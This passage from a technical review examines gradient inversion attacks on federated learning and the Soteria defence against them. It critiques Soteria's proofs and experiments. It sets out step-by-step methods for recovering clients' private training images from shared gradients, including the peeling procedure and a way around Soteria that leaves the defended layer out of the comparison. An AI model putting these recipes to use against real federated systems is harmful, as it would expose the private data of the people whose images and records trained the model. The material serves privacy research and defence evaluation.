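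Here x⊗x⊗x is a three-dimensional table (a tensor) whose entry at position (a, b, c) is the product of the a-th, b-th and c-th values of x. A sum of B two-dimensional tables x⊗x can usually be decomposed in many ways, but the three-dimensional sum has only one decomposition if the images are linearly independent, and that decomposition gives the images. With ReLU, the cubic term averages to zero, so the attacker uses a fourth-order polynomial instead.

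The guarantee for the efficient version of the attack covers batches up to roughly the fourth root of the input size d, ignoring constants and logarithms, or about seven images for CIFAR-10. The network's width m must exceed d by some factor, and the reconstruction error shrinks in proportion to √(d/m). ConvBig's first fully connected layer falls outside the guarantee because it has 5,184 inputs and only 2,000 neurons. The experiments were small, testing batches of two synthetic inputs on a network with 5,000 neurons, and pairs of handwritten digits.

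In deeper networks, the attacker uses the tensor to recover the values entering the last hidden layer, then works back through the earlier layers to the input. With random weights and sigmoid or tanh activations, the attacker can do this by inverting one layer at a time. Wang and colleagues analysed only fully connected layers and left convolutional ones to future work.

The proof matters mainly for interpreting failed attacks. Several earlier researchers had concluded that a gradient can't identify the images without prior knowledge of what images look like. Wang and colleagues argue that an attack is more likely to fail because of a poor search than because the gradient lacks the information. A poor search could also explain the result of Sun and colleagues' test with convolutional gradients, but the theorem covers only fully connected networks, so it doesn't show what convolutional gradients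 contain.

### Peeling a batch one image at a time

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, use the rows that only one image activates. They recover that image by division, subtract it from the gradient and look again:

1. Divide every row of the weight gradient by its bias gradient, which gives one candidate per neuron.
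2. Run each candidate through a copy of the model and check, for every possible label, whether the resulting errors match the observed bias gradients. A real image matches for its true label, and a blend of images matches for none.
3. Compute the gradient of the images that pass and subtract it.
4. Repeat, since a neuron that two images activated may now have only one left.

In the earlier example with inputs (2, 0, 1) and (0, 4, 1), if the second image leaves output 1 inactive, the two rows of the summed gradient are (0.6, 0, 0.3) and (−1.0, 0.8, −0.3), with bias gradients 0.3 and −0.3. Dividing the first row by its bias gradient gives (2, 0, 1). The server then computes the first image's share of the second row, (−1.0, 0, −0.5), and subtracts it. This leaves (0, 0.8, 0.2) with a bias gradient of 0.2, and dividing again gives (0, 4, 1).

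This could never start if each neuron fired at random for half the images, because with 100 images the chance that exactly one activates a given neuron would be about 10⁻²⁸. In practice, firing is very uneven because photographs have a lot in common. A neuron whose weights resemble the average photograph fires for nearly all of them, while one whose weights point in the opposite direction fires only for unusual ones. Unusual images, which were often darker in these tests, are therefore the first to leak.

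The passive version of the attack needs one gradient from one round. The table shows the average share of each batch that the attack recovered from a two-layer network with 1,000 ReLU neurons and random weights.

| Data | 64 examples | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
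| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 100% | 72.2% | 4.8% |
| Phone sensor readings (HARUS) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| Handwritten letters and digits (EMNIST) | 67.2% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

Recovering 94–100% of ImageNet batches of up to 128 images is a large advance on SPEAR++, whose limit Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi put at about 65 images for a network of the same width. But recovery collapses between 128 and 256 images, and at much smaller batch sizes on handwriting.

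The attack uses the gradient of the first layer, which has to be fully connected and followed by ReLU. It recovers exact inputs and their labels, so it needs no feature inversion. This is strong evidence that a fully connected layer leaks its input, but weak evidence about ordinary image classifiers, which begin with convolutions. The same procedure could in principle recover the features entering ConvBig's first fully connected layer, because the check in step 2 uses only that layer and the ones after it. The attacker would still have to invert those features to recover the image. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave convolutional first layers to future work.

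### When separation fails

*Mixing Gradients in Neural Networks as a Strategy to Enhance Privacy*, by Eloul, Silavong and colleagues, proposes making the mixture harder to undo without adding noise. It starts from the last layer, where cross-entropy loss keeps images with different labels apart, almost perfectly when there are many classes. In a face dataset with 5,749 people, an untrained network gives each person a probability of about 0.0002, so for two photographs of different people, the quotient contains the wrong photograph with a weight of only about 0.02%.

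This no longer works if the two images have the same label. For two cats and an untrained ten-class network, the cat row is −0.45 r₁ − 0.45 r₂ and every other row is 0.05 r₁ + 0.05 r₂. All ten rows are multiples of r₁ + r₂, so no method can separate the two cats from this layer's gradient alone.

Changing the loss to squared error has a similar effect. The error at each output is then proportional to the output minus its target, which is about as large for wrong classes as for the right one, so no image dominates the row for its own class.

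Eloul and colleagues attacked a single dense layer and the small convolutional network LeNet with three kinds of gradient matching, on handwritten digits and faces. On the dense layer, using identical labels or squared error made recovery rates very low for batches of four and six digits, while accuracy stayed about the same. On LeNet, this protection weakened as they added filters, which they attribute to the convolutional layers supplying enough equations to recover the data. This is further evidence that convolutional gradients should not be treated as harmless. They expect large residual networks to be even more vulnerable.

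They did not test the defence against attacks that separate features, and there is reason to doubt it would hold. In a hidden layer with ReLU, two cat images with the same label still activate different neurons, so their errors have zeros in different places. SPEAR and the peeling attack depend on those differences. A linear activation is a more reliable obstacle. Wang and colleagues show that with one, the gradient of their two-layer network contains only a single weighted sum of the whole batch. Few designers would accept that, because a network with only linear activations can learn only linear functions.

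### Pruned and random features

A client using Soteria computes one layer's gradient from pruned features r′ instead of r. Balunović and colleagues point out that the altered features go no further through the network, so the errors δ stay the same. The gradient becomes δ₁r′₁ᵀ + … + δ_B r′_Bᵀ, which is the same kind of mixture as before. If the pruned vectors are still linearly independent, the attacker should still be able to separate them and obtain r′. Any protection then has to come from the missing entries making feature inversion harder.

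The effect on each attack should differ, however:

- The Cocktail Party Attack already favours vectors with many zeros, so pruning might not hinder it at all. Kariyappa and colleagues didn't test this, but *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* (2024) later ran several defences against their attack and against a new one that recovers features with Wang and colleagues' method.
- Zhang and colleagues' attack reads only the last layer. Pruning the features of an earlier layer wouldn't touch that gradient, and pruning the last layer's features would give the attacker the pruned version. They tested no defence.
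- Wang and colleagues' method takes one measurement from each hidden neuron. If the client zeroed a random 80% of those neurons' values for the whole batch, 5,000 measurements would become 1,000 and the error would grow by a factor of about 2.2. They recommend perturbing the inputs and cite Soteria, but did not try it.
- The peeling attack would probably suffer most. A row that one image activates would still give r′, but the errors computed from r′ would not match the observed ones, which come from r. The check would reject a correct candidate, and nothing would get subtracted. Nobody appears to have tested this, or whether an attacker could replace the check.

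Random features behave differently if later layers use them, as in PRECODE, a defence that inserts a random step between layers. The gradient of a fully connected layer after that step is computed from the randomised features, so separation would recover them as accurately as ordinary ones, and the peeling check would pass. The noise would make only feature inversion harder. For a layer before the random step, the peeling check would fail because the server can't repeat the client's random draw and so can't predict the errors. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi did not test random features either.

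## Soteria: zeroing the features that reveal most

Sun and colleagues designed Soteria to close the leak they had found in the gradients of fully connected layers. Only the defended layer's gradient comes from the altered features r′. Sun and colleagues call the server malicious, but it only reads the updates, so it is a passive attacker.

### Two goals in one problem

The altered features have to satisfy two goals that conflict. An attacker who inverts r′ should get an image far from the client's image X, but r′ should stay close to r so that the model still learns. Sun and colleagues combine the goals in one constrained problem:

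maximise ‖X − X′‖ₚ over r′, subject to ‖r − r′‖_q ≤ ε

Here X′ is the image the attacker gets from r′, and ε is a limit the client sets. The subscripts p and q specify how to measure each distance. With p = 2, the first is the straight-line distance, so maximising it also maximises the MSE. With q = 0, the second is the number of entries in which r and r′ differ, so ε = 50 allows the client to change up to 50 features. Sun and colleagues chose these values because they lead to a simple rule and a sparse gradient, which takes less bandwidth to send.

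X′ depends on what the attacker does, so the derivation replaces the attacker with a function. Let f be the part of the network before the defended layer, so that r = f(X), and assume that f has an inverse f⁻¹, which turns features back into the image that produced them. Then X = f⁻¹(r) and X′ = f⁻¹(r′), so the client has to maximise the distance between f⁻¹(r) and f⁻¹(r′).

Nobody has a formula for f⁻¹, but close to r it behaves almost like a linear function. Let J be the table of derivatives of f, with one row per feature and one column per pixel value. The inverse function theorem gives the derivatives of f⁻¹ as J⁻¹, so to a first-order approximation

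X − X′ ≈ J⁻¹(r − r′)

The client can compute everything on the right-hand side. If it sets feature i to zero, the only nonzero entry of r − r′ is rᵢ, and the reconstruction changes by the vector rᵢcᵢ, where cᵢ is column i of J⁻¹. The length of this vector is the feature's score. The client zeroes the ε features with the largest scores.

The constraint in this derivation limits how many features the client changes but not by how much. The problem as stated therefore has no maximum, because a client could move X′ arbitrarily far by making one feature large enough. The rule only makes sense if changed features must become zero. Even then, the features with the highest individual scores may not form the best set, because the movements of two features can partly cancel.

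The assumed inverse is the weakest step in the derivation. In ConvBig, f turns 3,072 pixel values into 5,184 features, so most lists of 5,184 numbers, almost certainly including r′, are not the features of any image. In the larger of the two networks that Sun and colleagues tested, the layer sizes imply 1,152 features, so many images share the same ones. J is not square in either network, so it has no ordinary inverse. The derivation reasonably motivates a heuristic but doesn't show that the heuristic is optimal.

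### How the code computes the score

The published score for feature i is

‖rᵢ (∇_X f(rᵢ))⁻¹‖₂

The term in brackets is the derivative of one feature with respect to every pixel value, which is row i of J. For a CIFAR-10 image this is a vector of 3,072 numbers, and a vector has no inverse in the usual sense. The notes to the code that Sun and colleagues released give the calculation they actually use. Writing gᵢ for the vector, it is

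scoreᵢ = |rᵢ| / ‖gᵢ‖

This ratio is the length of the smallest image change that would bring the feature to zero, if the feature responded linearly. A small change Δ to the image changes the feature by gᵢ·Δ, so a change of a given length has the most effect when it is along gᵢ. A feature scores highly when its value is large and it responds only weakly to the pixels.

Soteria's rule selects features whose absence would mislead an attacker who takes the zeros as real values. These may be quite different from the features that carry the most information about the image. A feature that responds strongly to small changes in the image constrains the image tightly, yet the rule tends to keep such features in the gradient.

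Sun and colleagues describe the ratio as an approximation that saves computing time, and they say that computing the published score directly would defend better at a higher cost. If J does have an inverse, the ratio can never be larger than the full score ‖rᵢcᵢ‖, because gᵢ·cᵢ = 1 and so cᵢ is at least 1/‖gᵢ‖ long. It can be much smaller when two features respond to nearly the same pixels. Take an image with only two pixels, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and two features:

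r₁ = x₁ and r₂ = x₁ + 0.1x₂

Both features equal 1. Zeroing the first gives r′ = (0, 1), and the only image with those features is (0, 10), about 10 units from the true one. The full score of the first feature is therefore about 10, while the ratio is 1. The full score is large because the two features are nearly duplicates, so only an extreme image can have one at 0 and the other at 1.

Even the ratio takes a lot of computation, because each feature needs its own derivative with respect to the whole image. The client has to run the backward computation once per feature, which is 1,152 times per image in the larger test network, whereas ordinary training runs it once. *CENSOR* (2025), a later defence, notes the substantial computing overhead. The client sets the pruning rate, the share of features it zeroes, by choosing a percentile of the scores as the threshold.

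### One step of training on the client

For each image, the client does the following:

1. Run the image through the network as usual, using the true features r, and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of every layer as usual. For the defended layer, this gives the output errors δ and the weight gradient δrᵀ.
3. Score the features and set those with the highest scores to zero, which gives r′.
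4. Replace the defended layer's weight gradient with δr′ᵀ.
5. Update the local weights with the resulting gradient.

The features r′ appear only in step 4, so they have no effect on the network's prediction or the loss.

In the earlier example, the layer's input was r = (2, 0, 1). Suppose the derivative vectors of features 1 and 3 have lengths 4 and 0.5. Their scores are then 2/4 = 0.5 and 1/0.5 = 2, so a client that zeroes one feature chooses feature 3, even though feature 1 is twice as large. Feature 2 is already zero, so pruning it would hide nothing. The pruned input is r′ = (2, 0, 0).

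| | True weight gradient | Weight gradient from r′ | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | (0.6, 0, 0.3) | (0.6, 0, 0) | 0.3 |
| Output 2 | (−1.0, 0, −0.5) | (−1.0, 0, 0) | −0.5 |

Zeroing one feature sets the corresponding column of the weight gradient to zero. An attacker who divides either row by its bias gradient now gets (2, 0, 0), and the missing 1 would not appear in any row even if the layer had more outputs.

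The attacker still sees the exact gradient of everything except the defended layer's weights. The bias gradient equals δ, which the client computed from the true features. The gradients of later layers are computed from the true output z = Wr + b, and those of earlier layers from the error passed back through the defended layer, Wᵀδ. None of these involves r′. The attacker also knows that r′ agrees with r wherever r′ is nonzero.

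CENSOR describes Soteria as equivalent to masking the gradient of the protected layer, which is accurate for one image. In a batch, the published algorithm chooses which features to zero separately for each image, so a column of the gradient is zeroed only if that feature is zeroed for every image. In a batch of two, if feature 3 is zeroed for the first image but not the second, its column contains only the second image's contribution.

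When a client takes several local steps, it repeats the procedure at each one. The other layers' gradients are still exact for the client's current weights, but those weights drift from the ones ordinary training would have produced, because each earlier step left out part of the defended layer's gradient.

### The certified distance

Sun and colleagues call Soteria a provable defence because of a lower bound on how far the reconstruction must be from the original:

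‖X − X′‖ₚ ≥ ‖r − r′‖ₚ / ‖J‖ₚ

The norm ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which f can stretch a small change in the image, so if the features of two images differ by some amount, the images must differ by at least that amount divided by ‖J‖. The proof takes one line from X − X′ = J⁻¹(r − r′).

The proof treats that equation as exact, but it is an approximation that holds for small changes. Soteria may zero 80% of a layer's features. A bound valid for large changes would need the largest value of ‖J‖ anywhere between X and X′, and would usually be weaker.

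The certified distance also has to be fairly large to protect an image. For a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1, the MSE is the squared distance divided by 3,072. A distance of 1 gives an MSE of about 0.0003, which is too small to notice. An MSE of 0.01 (20 dB), at which the image is often still recognisable, requires a distance of about 5.5. Sun and colleagues do not report the size of the bound for the networks they tested.

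The more serious limitation is the definition of X′. The theorem covers f⁻¹(r′), the image whose features are exactly r′, so it applies only to an attacker who treats the zeros as the true feature values. Any other attacker can reconstruct an image closer to the original than the certified distance.

The two-pixel example shows this. Its features are linear, so the first-order equation is exact. Zeroing the first feature changes r by a distance of 1, and ‖J‖ is about 1.42, so the theorem certifies that the reconstruction is at least 0.71 from the true image. An attacker who inverts r′ as given gets (0, 10), which is much farther away than that. An attacker who suspects that the zero is artificial and ignores it still knows that x₁ + 0.1x₂ = 1 and that pixels lie between 0 and 1, so x₁ must be between 0.9 and 1. Guessing the middle of the range gives (0.95, 0.5), which is only 0.50 from the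 true image, less than the certified minimum of 0.71.

This attacker's only extra knowledge was the range of pixel values. Real attackers can also use an image prior, which would rule out most of the strange images that f⁻¹(r′) could produce, and the exact gradients of all the other layers. The theorem does not limit these attackers.

A guarantee against reconstruction has to hold for every attacker. *Optimal Defenses Against Gradient Reconstruction Attacks* (2024) derives a lower bound on the reconstruction error of any attacker for two simpler defences, adding noise and zeroing gradient entries. Balunović and colleagues attribute the general lack of such guarantees partly to the absence of a mathematically rigorous model of the attacker, which leaves researchers to test defences against existing attacks. Yue and colleagues class Soteria as a heuristic defence without provable privacy guarantees,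 although the title of the Soteria paper includes the word "provable".

### The convergence theorem

Removing part of a gradient could also stop the model from learning. Sun and colleagues address this with a second theorem, about FedAvg with Soteria applied to one layer, which adapts an earlier proof for FedAvg on non-IID data. It assumes that each client's loss is smooth and strongly convex. Strongly convex means that the loss curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount μ, like a bowl, so it has a single lowest point and no flat regions. It also assumes limits on the size and randomness of the gradients and on the size Λ of the errors at the defended layer's outputs. The conclusion is

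E[F(W_T)] − F* ≤ 2κ/(γ + T) · [ (Q + C)/μ + (μγ/2)·E‖W₀ − W*‖² ]

The left-hand side is the expected gap between the loss after T training steps and the lowest possible loss F*. W₀ is the starting point and W* is the best set of weights. The constant κ is the ratio of the smoothness limit to μ, and γ is the larger of 8κ and the number of local steps per round. Q and C collect the terms for noisy gradients, differences between clients' data and the number of local steps. Soteria changes only Q and C, adding Λε in several places, because zeroing features changes the defended layer's gradient by at most Λε. The right-hand side shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so the theorem implies that a model trained with Soteria eventually reaches the same minimum as one trained without it, but more slowly.

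Neural networks do not satisfy the theorem's main assumption because their losses have many minima and flat regions, so the theorem does not apply to any of the image classifiers in this literature. This mismatch is common in convergence proofs and would not matter much if the theorem were a sound guide to simpler models.

The convergence theorem fails in a small example. Suppose there is one client and a model with one weight w and one feature, which always equals 1, and the loss is (w − 1)²/2. This loss is smooth and strongly convex, with its minimum at w = 1. If the client zeroes its only feature, the gradient is always zero. A model that starts at w = 0 therefore stays there with a loss of 0.5, while the theorem's upper bound on the gap between the loss and its minimum falls towards zero.

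The cause is that pruning shifts the gradient consistently. Random noise averages out over many steps, which is why the original proof for FedAvg can tolerate it, but a consistent shift does not average out. A correct version of the theorem would need a permanent gap that depends on how much the client prunes. Soteria's proof also measures the change in the features as a straight-line distance, while the algorithm's ε limits the number of changed features, which doesn't limit how far they move.

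The gap may well be small in practice. Clients prune only some of the features, and different images lose different ones, so most weights still get updates. Sun and colleagues checked convergence by training logistic regression on handwritten digits (MNIST) across 100 devices, each holding images of two digits. In each round, five or ten devices made five or ten local passes in batches of 32. The loss converged well with ε = 50. But logistic regression has a single layer that takes the image itself as input, so it has no intermediate features to protect, and zeroing 50 of the 784 pixel values is a mild change. Experiments are still needed to show whether a real classifier stays accurate.

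### The experiments on privacy and accuracy

Sun and colleagues divided MNIST and CIFAR-10 among 100 clients. Each client held 100 images from each of two random classes. In every round, ten random clients each made one pass over their data, or about seven steps, with a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 0.01. Training took 200 rounds on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10.

They attacked the gradients of single images, because that is the easiest case for gradient matching. The first attack was DLG with its original L-BFGS optimiser, which ran for 300 iterations on a network with four convolutional layers. The second was Geiping and colleagues' cosine attack with the Adam optimiser, which ran for 120 iterations on a network with nine convolutional layers. In both networks, the defended layer was the only fully connected layer, which had ten outputs.

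The Soteria paper compares its defence with gradient compression, which zeroes the smallest entries of the whole gradient, and with adding Gaussian or Laplacian noise. It labels the noise defence differential privacy, after the formal guarantee that a single example can change the update only slightly.

| Defence | What they varied | Range against DLG | Range against the cosine attack |
|---|---|---|---|
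| Soteria | Share of the fully connected layer's gradient set to zero | 1–40% | 1–80% |
| Gradient compression | Share of the whole gradient set to zero | 1–80% | 1–90% |
| Gaussian or Laplacian noise | Scale of the noise | 0.0001–0.1 | 0.0001–0.1 |

For each setting, the Soteria paper reports the accuracy of the trained model, the MSE of the reconstructions, and the MSE above which people could no longer recognise the image. Soteria passed that threshold without any loss of accuracy. The other defences lost up to 6 percentage points of accuracy against DLG and up to 9 against the cosine attack. Soteria also reached an MSE up to 160 times higher than the baselines without losing accuracy.

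The 160-fold figure is less impressive than it sounds. Soteria kept its accuracy up to an MSE of 0.8, so a ratio of 160 would put the baseline at about 0.005. On a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker who ignores the gradient and returns a plain grey image gets an MSE of at most 0.25. An MSE of 0.8 means either that the pixels were on a wider scale, which Sun and colleagues do not specify, or that the attacker's search went far outside the range of real pixel values. In the second case, the ratio mostly measures how badly the search failed, because a higher MSE offers no extra privacy once a reconstruction is worse than a grey image.

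The reconstructed images give a more informative comparison of Soteria with gradient compression. The cosine attack's reconstruction of one CIFAR-10 picture of a car became unrecognisable when Soteria pruned 50–60% of the fully connected layer. With gradient compression, the car was still recognisable after the client zeroed 80% of the entire gradient.

In that network, the fully connected layer has about 11,500 weights and the convolutional layers about 2.4 million. Pruning 60% of the fully connected layer removes about 6,900 well-chosen entries, or 0.3% of the gradient, but it did more to stop this attack than 80% compression, which removes about 1.9 million small entries. This supports the idea that the attack depended heavily on the features in the fully connected layer, although the evidence comes from only one image.

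The small example shows why compression does so little to hide the features. The client's gradient for this layer has eight entries, six for the weights and two for the biases. Zeroing the four smallest leaves

| | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | (0.6, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Output 2 | (−1.0, 0, −0.5) | −0.5 |

Compression leaves the second row unchanged, so dividing it by its bias gradient still gives (2, 0, 1) exactly. Compression keeps the largest entries, which tend to be in the rows with the largest errors, and a single complete row is enough to recover the features. Soteria zeroes only the two entries in the third column, so the attacker can no longer recover the third feature from this layer.

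Gradient compression is also an easy baseline to beat. Its original purpose was to reduce communication, and Yue and colleagues argue against treating privacy as a by-product.

### Why the accuracy held up

Sun and colleagues give two reasons why Soteria reduces accuracy only slightly. Soteria does not perturb the convolutional layers, so the network still learns to extract good features. They also argue that the features it prunes are mostly irrelevant to the prediction, so losing their gradient does little harm.

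The first reason is convincing because the defence leaves more than 99% of the gradient unchanged in the larger network. The second needs more evidence. The score does not use the label or the loss, so it is not designed to select irrelevant features, and it favours large values, which often matter to the output. Sun and colleagues did not compare Soteria with pruning the same number of features at random, which would have shown whether the score helps accuracy or privacy.

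Soteria doesn't change the prediction, because the true features still go forward. The only effect is that the weights leaving a pruned feature get no update from that image, though they may still be updated by other images that keep the feature. If g is the true gradient for a single image and g′ is the same gradient with some entries zeroed, then g·g′ = ‖g′‖², which is positive unless g′ is zero. A small enough gradient descent step using g′ therefore still lowers the loss for that image.

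### What the tests left out

Both test networks had only one fully connected layer, which suited the defence. The tests did not cover networks like ConvBig, where other fully connected layers still leak their inputs.

Soteria leaves all of the larger test network's roughly 2.4 million convolutional gradient entries unchanged. The evidence that an attack fails without the features came only from the tiny one-convolution network, so we can infer little from it about the larger one.

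The attacks were also brief. The cosine attack ran for 120 iterations, whereas Balunović and colleagues used 4,000 when they tested Soteria with the same objective. DLG ran for 300 iterations with an optimiser that often fails from a bad starting image. The reported MSE therefore reflects both the defence and the weak search, and the results don't separate the two effects. The weak search affects every defence in the comparison, so their ranking may hold under a stronger search, but the claim that images became unrecognisable may not.

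Sun and colleagues do not say how far they had trained the models before attacking them. Gradients from early in training are usually easier to invert, so Balunović and colleagues recommend testing defences throughout training. The evidence on images is also narrow, because MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain small, simple pictures. Sun and colleagues judged recognisability from an MSE threshold, although they acknowledge that an image people can't recognise may still contain private information. In later tests on medical images, *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning* (2025) found Soteria's protection of a single layer fragile.

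The most important omission from these tests is an attacker who knows about the defence. The gradient-matching attacks tested look for an image whose gradient equals the observed one in every entry, including the columns that Soteria has set to zero. The true image's gradient isn't zero there, so even a perfect search would not return that image.

An attacker who knows about Soteria can easily work around it. For a single image, the zeroed columns are visible in the gradient. If the attacker leaves them out of the comparison, the true image matches every remaining entry exactly and is again a best possible solution. Some columns will be zero because their features were inactive anyway, but the attacker loses little by omitting those too.

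It is reasonable to expect an attacking server to know about Soteria, since the server usually coordinates federated training and would have to agree to clients altering their updates. Balunović and colleagues regard relying on the attacker's ignorance of the defence as security through obscurity. A fair test of Soteria would have let the attacker choose which parts of the gradient to match.

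## Leaving the defended layer out of the attack

In *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*, Balunović and colleagues work out what the best possible attacker would do against any defence. In practice, their attack on Soteria is ordinary gradient matching that ignores the gradient of the defended layer.

### The best possible attacker

The framework treats a defence as a probability distribution p(g|x), which gives the chance that a client holding image x sends gradient g. Without a defence, all the probability is on the true gradient. If the client adds Gaussian noise, the distribution becomes a bell curve centred on the true gradient. The prior p(x) gives how likely each image is before the attacker has seen any gradient.

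The attacker succeeds if the reconstruction is within some distance δ of the true image. After seeing g, the attacker should therefore choose the point x₀ whose surrounding ball of radius δ is most likely to contain the true image. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image given the gradient is p(g|x)p(x)/p(g). The term p(g) is the same for every candidate, so the best attacker solves

maximum over x₀ of ∫ p(g|x) p(x) dx, taken over the ball of radius δ around x₀

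Balunović and colleagues call this attacker the Bayes optimal adversary. No other attacker who sees the same gradient can succeed more often.

For example, suppose there are only two possible images and the gradient is a single number. Image A has a prior of 0.9 and a true gradient of 0, and image B has a prior of 0.1 and a true gradient of 1. The client adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the attacker observes 0.7. This is closer to B's gradient, but p(g|x)p(x) is about four times as large for A, so the attacker should guess A. With a standard deviation of 0.1, B is overwhelmingly more likely given the same observation, because the prior matters less when the defence hides less.

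Nobody can solve the problem exactly for photographs, because the true p(x) is unknown and the integral covers thousands of dimensions. Balunović and colleagues use total variation for the prior and replace the integral with an average over k points sampled from the ball. The attacker then uses the Adam optimiser to maximise the average of

log p(g|x) + β log p(x)

where β sets the weight of the prior.

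DLG and Inverting Gradients are special cases of this objective with a single point at the centre of the ball. If the client adds Gaussian noise with variance σ², then log p(g|x) is a constant minus ‖g − ∇W(x)‖²/(2σ²), where ∇W(x) is the true gradient of image x. With a uniform prior over images, maximising the objective minimises the squared distance between g and ∇W(x), as DLG does. Inverting Gradients corresponds to a total-variation prior and a p(g|x) that depends on the cosine between the gradients.

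Each attack therefore relies on an assumption about the defence. DLG is a sensible attack on a client that adds Gaussian noise, but Soteria doesn't add any.

### What knowing the defence is worth

To measure the cost of a wrong assumption, Balunović and colleagues used defences simple enough for p(g|x) to have an exact formula. In the most revealing one, the client sets a random half of the gradient entries to zero and then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to all of them. If t is an entry of the trial image's gradient, the observed value either is pure noise around 0 or is noise around t, with equal probability. The density of each observed entry gᵢ is then proportional to

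½ exp(−gᵢ²/2σ²) + ½ exp(−(gᵢ − t)²/2σ²)

Suppose an entry's true value is 1 and the client zeroes it, so the attacker observes 0.05. Under squared distance, the true image gets a penalty of about 45 for this entry, while an image whose gradient there is 0.05 gets none. Under the correct formula, the two penalties differ by less than 1, because the attacker knows that a value near zero is probably an erased entry.

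The table gives the average PSNR over 100 single CIFAR-10 images on an untrained convolutional network.

| Defence | Correct p(g\|x) | Squared distance | Absolute distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 21.86 | 21.81 | 21.49 | 21.53 |
| Laplacian noise | 21.87 | 21.02 | 21.89 | 20.87 |
| Half the entries zeroed, Gaussian noise | 20.73 | 16.60 | 16.20 | 18.73 |
| Half the entries zeroed, Laplacian noise | 20.54 | 16.25 | 16.13 | 17.40 |

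In the third row, the informed attacker does about 4 dB better than squared distance, which makes its error about 2.6 times smaller. The first two rows serve as a check, because squared distance already has the right form for Gaussian noise and absolute distance has the right form for Laplacian noise. In both cases, knowing the formula gives the attacker no advantage.

The Gaussian rows also show how much of a defence's apparent success can come from the attacker's ignorance. Zeroing half the entries lowers reconstruction quality by 5.2 dB for the attacker who uses squared distance, but by only 1.1 dB for the informed attacker. After 500 training steps, the informed attacker still did best, reaching 18.67 dB against 15.61 for squared distance and 16.74 for cosine.

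They tuned the settings of every attack partly by PSNR, which a real attacker can't compute without the original images, so all of these figures are somewhat optimistic. The tuning also leaves some random variation. On the network trained for 500 steps, squared distance beat the informed attack by 0.7 dB against Gaussian noise, although the two are nearly equivalent there. The 4 dB gap is much larger than this 0.7 dB difference.

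### Dropping one layer

Soteria has no comparably simple formula. In an earlier workshop version of their paper, Balunović and colleagues wrote that the best attack on it was intractable to compute and that a custom attack was more efficient. In the published paper, they justify the custom attack as an approximation to the best one.

They start by splitting the gradient by layer, so that log p(g|x) is a sum with one term for each layer. For each layer m other than the defended layer l, they model the exact gradient as Gaussian with a very small variance σ², so its term is −‖g_m − ∇W_m(x)‖²/(2σ²). As σ shrinks, these terms grow without limit and the defended layer's term matters less and less. The attacker can then drop that term and search for

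minimum over x′ of Σ ‖g_m − ∇W_m(x′)‖² + λ·TV(x′), summed over every layer m except l

where λ is the weight of the prior. The label is still easy to find, because Soteria leaves the gradient of the last layer's biases unchanged.

In the example from the last two sections, the client zeroed the entries 0.3 and −0.5 of the layer's weight gradient. An attacker who compares every layer finds a squared mismatch of 0.34 even for the true image. If the attacker leaves this layer out, the true image has no mismatch.

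An attacker who doesn't know which layer the client defends can run the attack once for each possible layer, leaving out that layer's gradient. In ConvBig, Soteria could be protecting any of three fully connected layers, so the attacker needs at most three runs. The true image can match all the remaining gradients only in the run that leaves out the defended layer, so the attacker should be able to identify that run by its much lower final mismatch.

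The derivation wrongly assumes that the defended layer's term stays moderate while the others become infinitely sharp. As *CENSOR* points out, the model and the image fully determine which features Soteria zeroes. The defended layer's term is therefore as sharp as the others, and the attacker loses information by dropping it. At a pruning rate of 80%, the discarded layer of ConvBig still contains about two million unaltered entries.

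An attacker could in principle keep the defended layer in the attack by applying Soteria's rule to each trial image. However, the rule needs one backward computation per feature, so 5,184 features and 4,000 search steps would take about 21 million backward computations per image. Dropping the layer takes much less computation, and it makes the pruning rate irrelevant, since the attack would work equally well if the client zeroed the whole layer.

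### The test on CIFAR-10

Balunović and colleagues attacked ConvBig with Soteria at a pruning rate of 80%, using Sun and colleagues' released code. Soteria defended the first fully connected layer, which directly follows the convolutions. They attacked one image at a time, from one random starting point per image, using the Adam optimiser for 4,000 iterations. They trained the network on batches of 32 and repeated the attack throughout the first ten epochs, or passes over the training data.

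Early in training, the reconstructions were almost perfect, and they became worse as training went on. The paper presents the Soteria results as a PSNR curve and a set of pictures, without a table. The pictures show 40 images reconstructed after the tenth training step, all very close to the originals. The attack also succeeded when the second-largest layer was defended instead of the largest, but this was tested only on a network trained for ten steps, so the evidence on later training comes from a single choice of layer.

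The paper is inconsistent about the attack's objective. Its appendix derives the attack with squared distance and states that this exact objective was optimised, but it also lists cosine similarity among the experimental settings. Both versions leave out the defended layer, so the inconsistency doesn't affect the main point.

A more serious limitation is that they trained the network without Soteria and applied the defence only when they attacked it, which saved computing time. This can't matter much after ten steps, because the weights have barely moved. It could matter after ten epochs, because a network trained with Soteria would by then have somewhat different weights. We can't tell from this experiment whether that network would leak more or less.

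The choice of network also helped the attacker. Balunović and colleagues acknowledge that cutting out a large layer makes reconstructions worse, and they chose ConvBig partly because more than one of its layers has a substantial share of the weights. They justify this by saying that networks rarely have most of their weights in one layer, but ConvBig's first fully connected layer holds about 84% of its weights. ConvBig helps the attacker because its second fully connected layer still has two million weights after the first is removed.

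Luo, Yau and Song (2025), in *SVDefense*, object that the theoretical analysis is based on specific network architectures. The formula for the best attacker holds for any network, so the objection applies more strongly to the experiments. In Sun and colleagues' test networks, an attacker who left out the only fully connected layer would have just the convolutional gradients, and Balunović and colleagues did not try this.

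### Networks leak most at the start of training

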